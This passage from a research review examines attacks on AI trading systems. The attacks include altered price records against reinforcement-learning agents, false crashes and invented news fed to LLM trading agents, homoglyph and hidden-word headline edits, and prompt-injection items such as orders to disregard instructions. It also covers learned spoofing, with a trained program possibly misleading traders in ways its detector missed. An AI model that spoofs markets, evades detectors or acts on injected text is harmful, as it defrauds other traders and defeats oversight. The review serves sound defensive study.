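The more elaborate method did worse, probably because Faghan and colleagues limited it to 100 rounds of search and corrected its results afterwards. Attempts were more likely to succeed when they were rare, possibly because altered records stay in the agent's ten-minute window and change what it owns, so a constant attacker soon faces an agent in an unusual state. Even infrequent attacks lowered the agent's total reward.

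The TensorTrade agent was much harder to fool. When the attacker interfered at every step, FGSM changed the type of action (buy, sell or wait) in 6 of 242 attempts, and Carlini–Wagner in 6 of 246. No targeted attempt produced the exact action the attacker wanted.

The agent's total reward still fell by millions of points, but the size of that fall is a poor measure of the effect on profit. The reward is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return by how much the return varies. A return of 1 per cent gives a ratio of 0.5 if the variation is 2 per cent, but 1,000,000 if the variation is 0.000001 per cent. A few steps in which the portfolio barely moved could therefore account for most of the total.

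Net worth is a better measure than reward. Faghan and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of reward did not necessarily match the effect on the portfolio. In their plots, net worth changed by a few hundred dollars at most under the untargeted attacks and by about $2,000 under the targeted ones.

Both attacks are causal, because the attacker uses only records that have already arrived. Faghan and colleagues suggest that an outsider could copy the network by training another one to imitate the agent's visible actions. They did not test this, so the results for altered records apply only to an attacker who already has the network.

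### A false crash shown to a language model

*TradeTrap* includes a similar test on an LLM trading agent. The agent started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 Nasdaq companies, using recorded data from one October. The attacker controlled the software tool that supplied prices and social media posts, and could replace both from a chosen date. The attacker knew nothing about the language model's weights and scripted the false data in advance.

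The script showed a crash on 22 October and a rapid recovery the next day. The agent bought heavily during the crash and sold everything during the recovery. This would have been very profitable at the scripted prices, but the agent's orders went through at true market prices, so it missed that profit and gave up its earlier plan.

Buying and selling at nearly the same true price costs little except fees and the gap between the bid and the ask. *TradeTrap*'s backtest leaves out fees and slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained, so it understates these losses. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* includes a fee of half a cent per share and allows for slippage. The false prices and false posts in *TradeTrap* arrived together, so the test cannot show whether the prices alone would have fooled the agent.

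### Steering a forecast without making it much less accurate

An attacker who wants the victim to buy has to control the direction of the forecast, and a large error may not help. The attacks in *Targeted Manipulation* build the direction into the quantity they minimise. If $m$ is the slope of the forecast, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} c\,e^{-tdm} & \text{for a rise } (t = 1) \text{ or a fall } (t = -1) \\ c\,m^2 & \text{for a flat forecast } (t = 0), \end{cases}$$

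where $c$ and $d$ are constants. With both set to 1 and a rise as the target, a slope of −1 gives a loss of 2.72 and a slope of 1 gives 0.37. The attack uses the model's gradient to find price changes that reduce this loss. The attacker therefore does not have to write out a complete false forecast for every stock.

One version of the attack measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and the other measures the slope of the line that best fits all the points. The next table compares the first version with an ordinary attack that maximises the forecast's error. Each attack could change a day's price by up to 2 per cent of the stock's median price.

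| Attack | Average forecast error | Average slope per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.15 | 3.37 cents |
| Maximise error | $3.38 | 3.48 cents |
| Slope attack, upwards | $2.26 | 6.76 cents |
| Slope attack, downwards | $2.23 | −0.02 cents |

The ordinary attack raised the error by more than half but left the slope almost unchanged. The slope attacks moved the trend as intended while adding 5 per cent or less to the error. A test that measured only accuracy would therefore rank the ordinary attack above the slope attacks, although the slope attacks are more useful to someone trying to influence a trade. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the upward attack still raised the slope by 30 per cent.

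*Targeted Manipulation* does not simulate trades. If a system buys whenever the forecast rise exceeds a threshold, doubling a forecast rise that already exceeds it would change nothing. The downward attack left the average forecast almost exactly flat, which could stop a system from buying but would not usually make it sell short. The averages cover many stocks, so the effect on trades would depend on how many individual forecasts crossed the threshold.

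A detector did little better than chance against these attacks. It was 93 per cent accurate at recognising another kind of attack, in which a neural network generated whole price series. Nearly all of those series had the same shape, a jump followed by a steep drop.

The attack is white-box and targeted. As tested, it is also non-causal, because it adjusted 300 days of prices together and the change to an early price could depend on later ones. The paper proposes that the attacker would plant code in the software that runs the model. This attacker could rewrite the stored price history just before each forecast, so they would not need future data. But someone with that much access might find it easier to alter the orders directly.

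Earlier studies of share prices also measured only the effect on the forecast. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) applied FGSM and a repeated version of it to three kinds of network that forecast Google's share price. The convolutional network was the most sensitive. *Investigating Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Time Series Models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) attacked a convolutional network with FGSM, with a new method called the Single Value attack, and by flipping labels in the training data. All three attacks significantly reduced the network's accuracy. According to *Targeted Manipulation*, this was a simple three-layer network that used Google share prices from 2006 to 2018.

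FGSM needs the network's gradient, so it is a white-box attack. Its standard untargeted form also needs future information when used against price forecasts, because it pushes the output away from the correct answer, which is not yet known. Faghan and colleagues avoided this problem by pushing the agent away from its own preferred action.

### The victim's loss and the attacker's gain

The next table sets out what each attack requires and what the researchers measured.

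| Attack | Causal? | Targeted? | Access to the model | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Ephemeral Threat*, one false day | Yes | No | None | Victim's return |
| Faghan and colleagues, delay | Yes | No | None | Victim's reward |
| Faghan and colleagues, altered record | Yes | Both versions | Full | Victim's reward and net worth |
| *TradeTrap*, false crash | Yes | No single forced trade | None, but controls the data tool | Victim's portfolio |
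| *Targeted Manipulation* | No, as tested | Yes | Full | Forecast slope and error |
| Gallagher and colleagues, FGSM | No, in its standard form | No | Full | Accuracy |

None of these studies gives the attacker a trading account, so none measures the attacker's profit. The first four measure the victim's loss, and the last two measure only the model's output.

The victim's loss and the attacker's gain can be very different. If a false price makes the victim buy 1,000 shares at $100 and the stock then falls to $99, the victim loses $1,000, but the benefit goes to whoever sold those shares. The seller is unlikely to be the attacker, unless the attacker was offering shares at the best price at that moment.

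An attacker could instead buy 1,000 shares just before the victim does. If the victim's order pushes the price up to $100.02, the attacker can sell and make $20 before fees. The attacker keeps that profit even if the stock later rises and the victim also gains. If the victim's order is too small to move the price, the attacker earns nothing.

This plan works only if the attacker knows which way the victim will trade and roughly when. An attacker with a reliable targeted attack would know this, but the attacker in *The Ephemeral Threat* would have to guess. That attacker's stated goal is only to reduce the victim's profit, which might suit a saboteur or a resentful former employee but would not make a thief any money.

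A backtest can reasonably use recorded prices to estimate the victim's loss from a false feed, because a small system's changed trades would hardly move the price of a large company's shares. It can't use them to estimate the attacker's gain in the example above, because all of that gain comes from the victim's order moving the price.

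## Simulated markets in which the attacker must trade

Measuring an attacker's profit requires a market in which prices respond to orders, such as an agent-based simulation. In this kind of simulation, trading programs that each follow their own rule send orders to an artificial exchange, and those orders determine prices. An attacker can move prices in such a market, but the attacker's own orders can also fill at a bad moment.

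Suppose an attacker buys 100 shares at $9.01 and then posts a fake order to buy 1,000 more at $8.99. If other programs respond by bidding $9.03, the attacker sells to them, cancels the fake order and makes $2. But if a large seller arrives first, the fake order may fill and leave the attacker with 1,000 unwanted shares. Selling those at $8.95 would lose $40, as much as twenty successful attempts would make.

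Three of the studies below use ABIDES, an open-source market simulator. Its exchange keeps an order book, and each trader sends it orders and receives market data with its own delay. The usual population includes noise traders, who trade at random, and value traders, who buy when the price is below their private estimate of the stock's value. It also includes momentum traders, who follow recent price trends, and market makers.

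### An attacker trained against one trader

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati used ABIDES to train one reinforcement-learning program to harm another. They attacked three traders. The "baseline" is a single neural network, and the "ensemble" uses whichever of three learning algorithms has performed best. The third, supplied by an unnamed industrial partner, resembles the ensemble but has confidential improvements. Each trader's inputs are its cash and shares, the ten best prices on each side of the order book with their sizes, and three standard indicators of price trends.

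The attacker starts with the same budget as the victim and can influence it only by trading. Through trial and error, the attacker learns to maximise the reward

$$R = \alpha\,(B + P - \hat{P}) + \left|\pi(a \mid S) - \pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{S})\right|.$$

The second part measures the effect on the victim's decision. Here $\pi(a \mid S)$ is the probability that the victim's network gives to its action $a$ in market state $S$, and the hats mark the action and state after the attacker's order. If the victim would have bought with probability 0.9 but now sells with probability 0.6, this part is 0.3. The measure is imperfect because a complete reversal, from buying with probability 0.9 to selling with probability 0.9, would score zero.

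The first part concerns money. $B$ is cash, $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the value of a shareholding before and after the attacker acts, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to money. The paper does not make clear whose shares these are. As printed, the reward rises when the shares lose value, which would make sense for the victim's shares but not for the attacker's.

Ataiefard and Hemmati ran each simulated trading day twice, once with the attacker and once without, and compared the victim's results. They did this for at least 50 days with each of three mixes of background traders. The next table averages the results over the three mixes.

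| Victim | Cut in profit per step | Cut in profit per day | Attacker's loss, as a share of its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 139.4% | 87.9% | 16.7% |
| Ensemble | 93.7% | 74.5% | 25.9% |
| Industrial | 85.5% | 66.8% | 40.0% |

The paper's summary gives the per-step figures, in which a cut of more than 100 per cent means that a profit became a loss. Yet the baseline trader kept about an eighth of its daily profit. The two measures differ because steps with tiny profits can dominate an average of percentages. If one step's profit falls from $1 to −$9 and another's stays at $100, the average cut is 500 per cent, but total profit falls by about 10 per cent. The daily figures are therefore a better guide to the damage, which is still large.

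The attack was also expensive. Ataiefard and Hemmati regard it as efficient because the attacker's percentage loss is smaller than the victim's, but they measure the victim's loss against its profit and the attacker's against its capital. If both started with $100,000 and the victim, the industrial trader, would normally have made $1,000 that day, it would lose $668 of that profit and the attacker would lose about $40,000.

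Only 10 to 18 per cent of the victims' losses came from trades with the attacker, so the attacker could not have recovered its costs from those trades. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attacker mostly worked by pushing the order book into states unlike those the victim had trained on. As tested, the method would suit a saboteur willing to lose money to cause damage, but not someone who wanted a profit.

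The experiment lacks a comparison with an ordinary trader who has the same budget. A large trader placing random orders would also change prices, and the victims had trained in markets without one, so some of the damage might have occurred regardless of what the attacker had learned.

### Where an attacker could see the victim's decisions

Ataiefard and Hemmati call their attack gray-box because the attacker does not know the victim's code, weights or training method. But at each step, the attacker receives the victim's inputs, its chosen action and the profit from that action. The attacker's reward also uses the victim's action probabilities, which normally stay inside the network. And it compares the victim's decision with the one it would have made if the attacker had done nothing, which nobody could observe in a live market.

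They justify the assumption by saying that traders' actions are public on many platforms, but this is not generally true of stock exchanges. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) points out that public market data is anonymous, so nobody can use it to trace two orders to the same trader. An outsider might recognise a program with an unusual habit, such as always ordering 137 shares, but a careful firm would vary its order sizes.

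Some observers can see more. A broker sees its clients' orders, including cancelled ones. Copy-trading services publish some users' trades so that others can imitate them, and some blockchain-based exchanges record every trade under the trader's wallet address. Even these observers would not see the network's probabilities and could not tell whether the program had decided to wait or was switched off.

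An outsider could instead build a surrogate trader, train the attacker against it in a private simulator where everything is visible, and then use only public data in the real market. This threat model would be much more realistic, but the attacker would have to operate without seeing the victim's latest action and against a network it had not trained against. Ataiefard and Hemmati trained the attacker against its victims and report no test of whether the attack transfers to other networks.

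### Spoofing without knowing the victims

Byrd's attacker needs no information about any particular trader. Byrd's ABIDES market has 500 random traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book traders. The order-book traders represent high-frequency firms. They predict short-term price moves from the waiting orders, using a simple rule instead of a neural network.

Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It buys shares, places fake buy orders to raise the price, and then sells. It keeps moving the fake orders so that they don't fill. Over 1,160 simulated days, the spoofer was profitable across a wide range of settings.

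He then replaced the script with a reinforcement-learning program that received a reward for profit and a small penalty for each message to the exchange. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether it could sell them at its target profit. After ten days of training, it had discovered spoofing by itself. A similar program that could not place or cancel waiting orders made only about $400 a day.

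The next table gives average daily profit per trader for different sizes of spoof order.

| Shares in spoof order | Spoofer | Fastest order-book trader | Each other order-book trader | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $63,851 | −$118,565 | $466 | $1,493 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $20,455 | −$293,520 | $1,223 | $3,818 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | −$101,012 | −$546,697 | $2,068 | $7,732 |
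| 2,000 | $96,195 | −$143,260 | −$614,292 | $2,523 | $8,627 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | −$214,718 | −$756,587 | $3,413 | $10,510 |

The spoofer's victims are the order-book traders, who lose more when the fake orders are larger. Most of them lost over six times as much with orders of 2,500 shares as with orders of 750. The spoofer's profit peaked at 1,500 shares and was half as much at 2,500. Byrd suggests that the spoofer, a learning program, suffered rare but catastrophic losses when its fake orders filled. A spoofer seeking profit would therefore stop at a moderate order size, though one seeking to harm other traders might use larger orders.

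With 1,500-share orders, the spoofer also received only 2.4 per cent of the roughly $5 million a day that the ten order-book traders together lost. Most of the rest went to the random traders, who happened to be selling when the order-book traders were overpaying. In Byrd's runs with an honest trader in the spoofer's place, all but the fastest order-book trader lost an average of $1,654 a day, which counts against his alternative explanation that the order-book traders had been exploiting the others and no longer could.

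Speed protected the fastest order-book trader, which made more money than the spoofer when the fake orders were small. The spoofer's delay to the exchange was 33 nanoseconds, while the order-book traders' delays were at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long. These experiments do not include an attacker on an ordinary connection, who would find it harder to cancel the fake orders in time.

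A firm could create such an attacker by accident. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) raises the same concern about programs meant only to carry out a large order cheaply. Because US law defines spoofing by intent, Byrd thinks a program's accidental spoofing may not currently be a violation. Byrd's later paper, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), gave a learning trader a language model for posting on a simulated social media feed.

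### When spoofing pays

A fake order is worth placing only if the benefit of the price movement it causes outweighs the risk that it fills. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a buyer who wants two shares. One is on sale at \$10 and the next at \$11, so buying both immediately costs \$21. In the next period, all prices will move up or down by \$1. If $p$ is the chance of a rise, waiting costs $19 + 4p$ dollars on average.

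The buyer can also post a fake sell order while waiting. This makes the market look weaker and lowers $p$, but there is a probability $q$ that somebody buys from the fake order. The buyer then has to replace that share at a loss of $1, so the average cost becomes

$$19 + 4p + q.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 without the fake order, waiting costs $21 and has no advantage over buying at once. If the fake order lowers $p$ to 0.4 and fills one time in ten, the cost drops to $20.70. If the fake order fills half the time, the cost is $21.10 and spoofing loses money.

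In their full model, Tao and colleagues find that spoofing is more attractive when fake orders rarely fill, when prices react strongly to them, and when buying and selling interest is evenly balanced beforehand. It is also more attractive when the spoofer wants to trade many shares relative to the number on offer. The model does not settle whether busy or quiet markets are easier to spoof. It has only one spoofer, and the other traders never suspect that an order is fake.

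Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, apply a similar calculation to individual orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They trained a small neural network to predict the range of likely price moves over the next second from recent trades and from the size, timing and position of recent orders. For somebody who wants to sell, the expected gain from a fake buy order of size $Q$, placed a distance $\delta$ below the best bid, is

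$$\Delta C(Q, \delta) = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost without the fake order}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost with it}].$$

The cost includes trading fees and the loss from selling off anything the fake order buys. A positive result means the fake order would save the seller money on average. Moving the fake order closer to the best price increases its effect on the predicted price, but also the chance that it fills.

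Because of fees, spoofing is profitable only if the fake order rarely fills. Fabre and Challet assume a genuine sale of only $100, a fee of 0.05 per cent on orders that trade immediately, and no fee on orders that wait in the book. Selling through a waiting order therefore saves 5 cents. If a $25,000 fake order raises the chance of selling this way by ten percentage points, the average saving is half a cent. If the fake order fills, selling the unwanted Bitcoin costs $12.50 in fees alone. Ignoring price changes, spoofing is therefore profitable only if the fake order fills less than once in 2,500 attempts. If the attacker had $10,000 to sell, the limit would be once in 25 attempts.

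Fabre and Challet ran the calculation on 88 million Bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024. Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31 per cent had a positive expected gain, meaning they could have worked as spoofs. It is unknown how many were placed as spoofs, because the data does not identify traders and so cannot show whether the same person was selling on the other side. Some probably came from honest market makers. The calculation also assumes that a large order fills completely or not at all, which Fabre and Challet acknowledge is unrealistic.

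The large orders that the method flagged were all away from the best price, by 0.07 per cent on average, compared with 0.04 per cent for other large orders. A spoofer who placed such orders would have little direct effect on a predictor that reads only the front queues. Fabre and Challet also found that adding Bitcoin orders shifted the predicted price of Ether, another cryptocurrency, more than adding Ether orders shifted the predicted price of Bitcoin. An attacker could therefore place the fake order in one market and the genuine one in another, and a check of either order book alone would miss the connection.

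### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

An attacker can also mislead other traders with genuine trades. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents research on this by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. Their simulated market contains investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means, and a few well-informed speculators. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs with a planning component that estimates how a trade today will affect later opportunities.

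Suppose good news raises a stock's true value from $100 to $102. The speculators buy until the price reaches $103, and the trend-followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $105. The speculators then sell to them, and the price returns to $102. Anyone who bought at $105 loses $3 a share.

The speculators have to cooperate for this to work, although each would gain by selling before the others once the price is high. When trend-following was strong, the programs in the simulations learned to cooperate without communicating, using rules in which a price beyond some threshold triggers a change in behaviour. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that simpler learning programs, which only react to past results, did not behave this way. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer and colleagues with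 showing, in earlier work that did not involve AI, that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend-followers.

These attackers need only enough traders who buy when the price rises, and do not need to know anything about a particular victim's model. A neural price predictor that had learned to follow trends could be one of these traders. But the attackers must commit real money and hold their positions until the trend followers buy. They also have a kind of inside knowledge, because they receive information about changes in the asset's value.

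### How limits and surveillance change the calculation

An attacker who can be punished has to subtract the expected penalty from any profit. Tao and colleagues quote a maximum US penalty of $1 million and ten years in prison for each count of spoofing. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million fine is enough to cancel a $100 profit. They also describe an earlier study by Miranda and colleagues, in which a learning trader's best strategy always included spoofing or similar orders unless the market imposed extra costs or fines.

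*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) compares two kinds of control. A *gate* checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it, while a *detector* looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. A gate that checks orders one at a time may stop one order for 60 lots (standard trading units) but accept six orders for 10 lots each. Capping the total size of a trader's waiting orders prevents traders from splitting orders to get past the gate.

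They tested these controls in their own simulator, where a formula raises prices when buy orders outweigh sell orders and lowers them in the opposite case. A search program designed spoofing schedules by varying the number, size, position and timing of the fake orders. The program's score fell whenever a schedule triggered one of the detector's written rules.

The next table shows how much the best schedule gained from its effect on prices, in tick-lots (one minimum price step on one lot). "Typical size" is the median quantity that other traders offer at the best prices.

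| Control | Strong price response | Response fitted to Microsoft shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.78 | 2.84 |
| Limit on each order | 8.24 | 3.14 |
| Total capped at twice the typical size | 6.14 | 2.68 |
| Total capped at the typical size | 3.32 | 1.37 |

None of these schedules triggered an alert in testing. A simple scripted spoofer gained 12.06 under the strong response but triggered an alert in every session, so evading the rules reduced the gain by only about a fifth. These figures are minimums, since a longer search against the Microsoft response with no controls raised the gain from 2.84 to 5.03.

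Except in the runs with the strictest cap, every schedule lost between 15.7 and 24.5 tick-lots per session because it paid the bid-ask spread on its genuine trades. The gains from moving the price only reduced that loss. Such a schedule might help someone who had to trade anyway, but it would not make money by itself.

A detector trained on examples did much better than the written rules. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions that used the searched schedules, but also 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. Its training examples came from the same family of schedules, so it might miss other kinds of spoofing. The strictest cap shut out the two large honest market makers almost completely.

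Nandi and colleagues also gave ordinary trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 1,680 sessions, the only alerts came from models accidentally trading with themselves. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design spoofing schedules that evade the rules, it refused all 240 times. These refusals offer a market little protection, because the search program didn't need a language model.

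Byrd used a detector differently, to train a trading program not to spoof. The program earned less reward whenever its recent orders resembled spoofing. Its daily profit was about $20,000, compared with $61,764 for the unrestricted program, and the detector's average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Byrd concludes that the program no longer learned to spoof. But most of the order-book traders still lost about $86,000 a day each, roughly fifty times as much as with an honest trader. The program may partly have learned to mislead them in ways the detector missed, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can stop only behaviour the detector recognises.

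Detectors that look for cancelled orders would not catch the speculators in Dou's market, which are programs whose orders are meant to fill. Proving manipulation would mean showing why the programs bought, which is difficult when they never communicated and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

### How closely simulated traders resemble real ones

Two studies that use the same simulator can get different results because they simulate different traders. Nandi and colleagues checked their price formula in a standard ABIDES market of 1,116 noise, value, momentum and market-making programs. A display of fake orders just behind the best price moved the mid-price by 0.09 half-spreads (a half-spread is half the gap between the bid and the ask) within a second, and a display six times as large moved it by the same amount. A display placed five price steps back moved it by 0.01, which was too small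 to distinguish from zero.

In Byrd's market, by contrast, larger fake orders did far more damage, and it made no difference whether they were three or eight levels back. The most likely reason is that he included ten traders who traded only in reaction to waiting orders. Nobody knows how many such traders a real market contains, partly because its data is anonymous. In the standard market, Nandi and colleagues detected no profit from displaying fake orders, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

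Real market data only partly fills this gap. Nandi and colleagues fitted their price response to five Nasdaq stocks on a single day in 2012, and Fabre and Challet fitted theirs to Coinbase orders. Both measured how prices moved after mostly genuine orders. A large genuine buyer may keep buying and push the price up, which a spoofer will not do, so the fitted models could overstate the effect of a fake order.

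The simulated victims also do not adapt. Byrd's order-book traders lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and keep using the same rule, whereas a real firm would stop trading or change its program. The networks that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked also did not change after training. These results are more informative about a victim's first encounter with an attack than about an attack that continues for weeks.

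Goldstein is more confident that simulations carry over to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but a trading algorithm will not change its behavior because it is in one. This is reasonable for the attacking programs, but the trend-followers they learned to exploit are also simulated. If real trend-followers react more slowly, or leave after a few losses, the same algorithm would learn a different strategy.

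A partial test is to run a strategy learned in simulation on more realistic data. Nandi and colleagues replaced their simulator's calm price history with recorded prices but kept the artificial response to orders. Schedules that had evaded every rule in simulation, with no gate in place, now triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. The larger price swings had brought the fake orders within reach of the schedule's own trades, or close enough to the best price for the rules to apply. A new search on the recorded prices reduced alerts to three or four sessions in 30, but under the strong price response the schedules lost about 70 per cent of their gain.

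## Experiments on trading models that read news and social media

To post a false story, an attacker needs only an account on a site that the victim's program reads, whereas placing orders takes capital and speed, and falsifying prices takes control of a data feed. The story can reach every program that reads the site, and the attacker loses almost nothing if it fails.

False text is also harder to check than false prices. A firm can compare two brokers' records of the same trades, but a report that a chief executive has resigned may be true even if only one person has posted it so far.

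Researchers attacked stock prediction models that read text before LLM trading agents became common. In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Dollars* (2022), Xie, Wang and colleagues made small changes to the wording of real tweets and added the altered copies to the input of three models. The copies looked like ordinary retweets, but they changed the models' forecasts and caused losses in simulated trading. This attack required a search for the most damaging words, whereas an invented story in plain English can be enough to manipulate an LLM trading agent.

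### Headlines with changes that readers cannot see

Rizvani and colleagues tested an attacker who alters the headlines about one company on one day. This takes more access than posting on social media, because the attacker has to work for the publisher or intercept the headlines on their way to the victim. Most of the practitioners they surveyed thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, but the researchers did not specify in the question how the attacker would get access.

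The victim system traded shares in ten large US companies for 14 months from February 2024, starting with $1 million. A language model matched each headline to a company and scored it from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The system averaged each day's scores, smoothed them over seven days and combined them with a price forecast. Without an attack, it earned 19.2 per cent, while a version that ignored the news earned 7.9 per cent.

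One attack replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the program fails to recognise the company and ignores the story. The other adds negative words that the web page hides from readers but still passes to the program. Rizvani and colleagues ran the simulation for each combination of company, day and attack, about 8,000 runs in all.

| Result | Look-alike letters | Hidden words |
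|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% no longer matched | 65.6% changed between good and bad |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst change in return | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The worst result was a fall of 17.7 percentage points in the return over the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes it as a fall in annual returns. Both attacks caused this fall by manipulating headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Since two different manipulations led to the same loss, the later trades probably mattered more than the details of the attack. In the best case for the victim, look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.58 percentage points.

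The average losses are also suspiciously large. Using the news for 14 months raised the system's return by 11.3 points, yet losing one company's headlines for one day lowered it by 3.7 points, about a third as much. One day's news about one company is unlikely to matter that much. More likely, the original run was partly lucky, as was probably also true in *The Ephemeral Threat*. Repeating the test with harmless one-day changes would show how much luck mattered.

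Rizvani and colleagues then replaced the original language model, FinBERT, with nine others. (The abstract gives a total of nine models, but the tables list ten.) Look-alike letters reduced the share of headlines matched correctly by about 80 percentage points for two other finance models, FinGPT and FinLLaMA, but by only 8 points for o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI.

The more robust model, o3, was less profitable without an attack. The system earned 19.5 per cent with FinLLaMA and 16.8 per cent with o3. A single day of look-alike letters changed the return by an average of 3.9 points with FinLLaMA and 0.5 points with o3. If all those changes were losses, one attack in 14 months would leave o3 slightly ahead, at 16.3 per cent against 15.6 for FinLLaMA.

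### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* has only a public account and cannot take over a news agency's account, as hackers did in the 2013 Associated Press hoax. The victim is a simple agent instructed to follow price trends. It makes each decision with one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

The researchers recorded the agent's decision for each of 15 US stocks. They then added one item to its news and asked it to decide ten more times. An attack succeeded if the agent changed its action (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares. None of 150 repeated decisions without an attack changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

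Some of the added items contained false information, and others contained instructions to the agent (*prompt injection*). The next table gives the share of decisions that changed.

| Content of the added item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| **False information, overall** | **61.7%** |
| One specific false event | 79.1% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
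| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| General talk about market mood | 50.7% |
| **Injected instructions, overall** | **13.8%** |
| Claims of authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Orders to disregard its instructions | 16.9% |
| Attempts to bypass its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse its tools | 6.7% |

*Fake News, Real Crashes* explains that false news doesn't require the agent to break any rule. The agent is supposed to trade on news, so it does so with bad information. The comparison with injected instructions slightly favours false information, because some of those instructions were attempts to make the agent misuse tools, and this agent had none. Without those attempts, injected instructions changed 16.2 per cent of decisions.

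The attacker did not need a surrogate model or a search for the best wording. Two invented reports, one about an executive's arrest and one about a resignation over false accounts, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every repeat. Because 15 stocks is a small sample, the researchers calculate that the true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent.

A second experiment imitated 22 specific events and recorded whether each decision changed the way the attacker intended. The agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 attempts and took the intended action in 474, or 48 per cent of all attempts. Most of the other 69 changes also suited the attacker, since 60 were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after reading bad news.

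False reports about regulators changed 67 per cent of decisions, and those about company leadership and insiders changed 64 per cent. Vague talk about a stock's prospects changed only 26 per cent. The most effective false reports were therefore often about events that could be checked against official records.

### Why some false reports failed

Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Adding an admission of uncertainty cut success by 60 to 80 per cent. The researchers conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility instead of to evidence it could verify.

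This conclusion needs more support, because the fall from 100 per cent to zero comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. *Fake News, Real Crashes* also cites an earlier study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. The agent is right to give less weight to an unsourced report, but its weakness is that it can't tell whether the named source really made the claim.

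The agent did check which company a story was about. When a report written for one company appeared in the news for another, it changed only 7 per cent of decisions. Most of those changes involved related businesses, such as other technology companies and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The researchers added as many as 240 other headlines to the news feed, but the false report still succeeded every time on all three stocks they tested. However, these headlines were general market news repeated from a set of twelve, and none contradicted the false report. Adding a quick denial from the company would be a more useful test.

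### What the agent was about to do

Made-up technical indicators changed 91 per cent of the agent's hold decisions but only 12 per cent of its buy decisions. The researchers suggest that false indicators can create a reason to trade where there was none, but cannot easily overturn a decision to buy that the real indicators support.

The way the study counts success may also help explain the gap between 91 and 12 per cent. An agent that plans to buy and then reads false indicators in favour of buying will still buy, so the study counts the attack as a failure even if the agent relied on them completely. The one set of indicators printed in the paper favours buying. If most of the others did too, this way of counting would account for much of the gap.

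Other results also depend on what the agents already planned to do. False reports of good earnings changed 71 per cent of decisions and false reports of bad earnings changed 22 per cent, but most of the agents owned nothing and had not planned to buy, so bad news could change little. In a separate test on stocks the agent already owned, every attack failed because the agent had planned to sell them anyway. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not show resistance to the attacks.

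On the day of the test, the agent planned to hold ten stocks and buy the other five, so differences between the two groups of companies could also have contributed to the difference in results between holding and buying. Testing the same stock on many days would separate the effect of the company from the effect of the plan.

### One trading day and a cheap model

The main experiment covers a single trading day, and the experiment with imitated events covers the next one. Repeating each attack ten times added little information, because the agent usually gave the same answer. For three of the five stocks the agent planned to buy, false information succeeded in exactly 40 per cent of attempts and injected instructions never succeeded. The 3,750 attempts with false information are better treated as 375 combinations of item and stock on one day.

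Success rates for individual stocks, which ranged from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon, may therefore be weak evidence about those companies. In a test on a different date, the agent planned to buy Amazon and Tesla instead of holding them.

The researchers give three reasons for using a cheap model:

- News loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, so a slow model would act too late.
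- A private investor's agent makes many decisions, and the most advanced models cost ten to a hundred times as much per decision.
- Open-source trading agents and retail brokers' services run on the same general class of model.

The first reason does not fit this agent well, because the agent uses daily prices and, in the paper's backtest, its orders wait until the market next opens. An extra minute of computation would hardly matter. Cost is a better reason for small accounts. At about $0.0005 per decision, GPT-4o-mini would cost less than $2 a year to make one decision a day on each of 15 stocks. A model a hundred times as expensive would cost about $189 a year, or almost 2 per cent of a $10,000 account.

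The researchers also tried five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. Two of the five attacks used false events, so that type of attack counts twice in the average.

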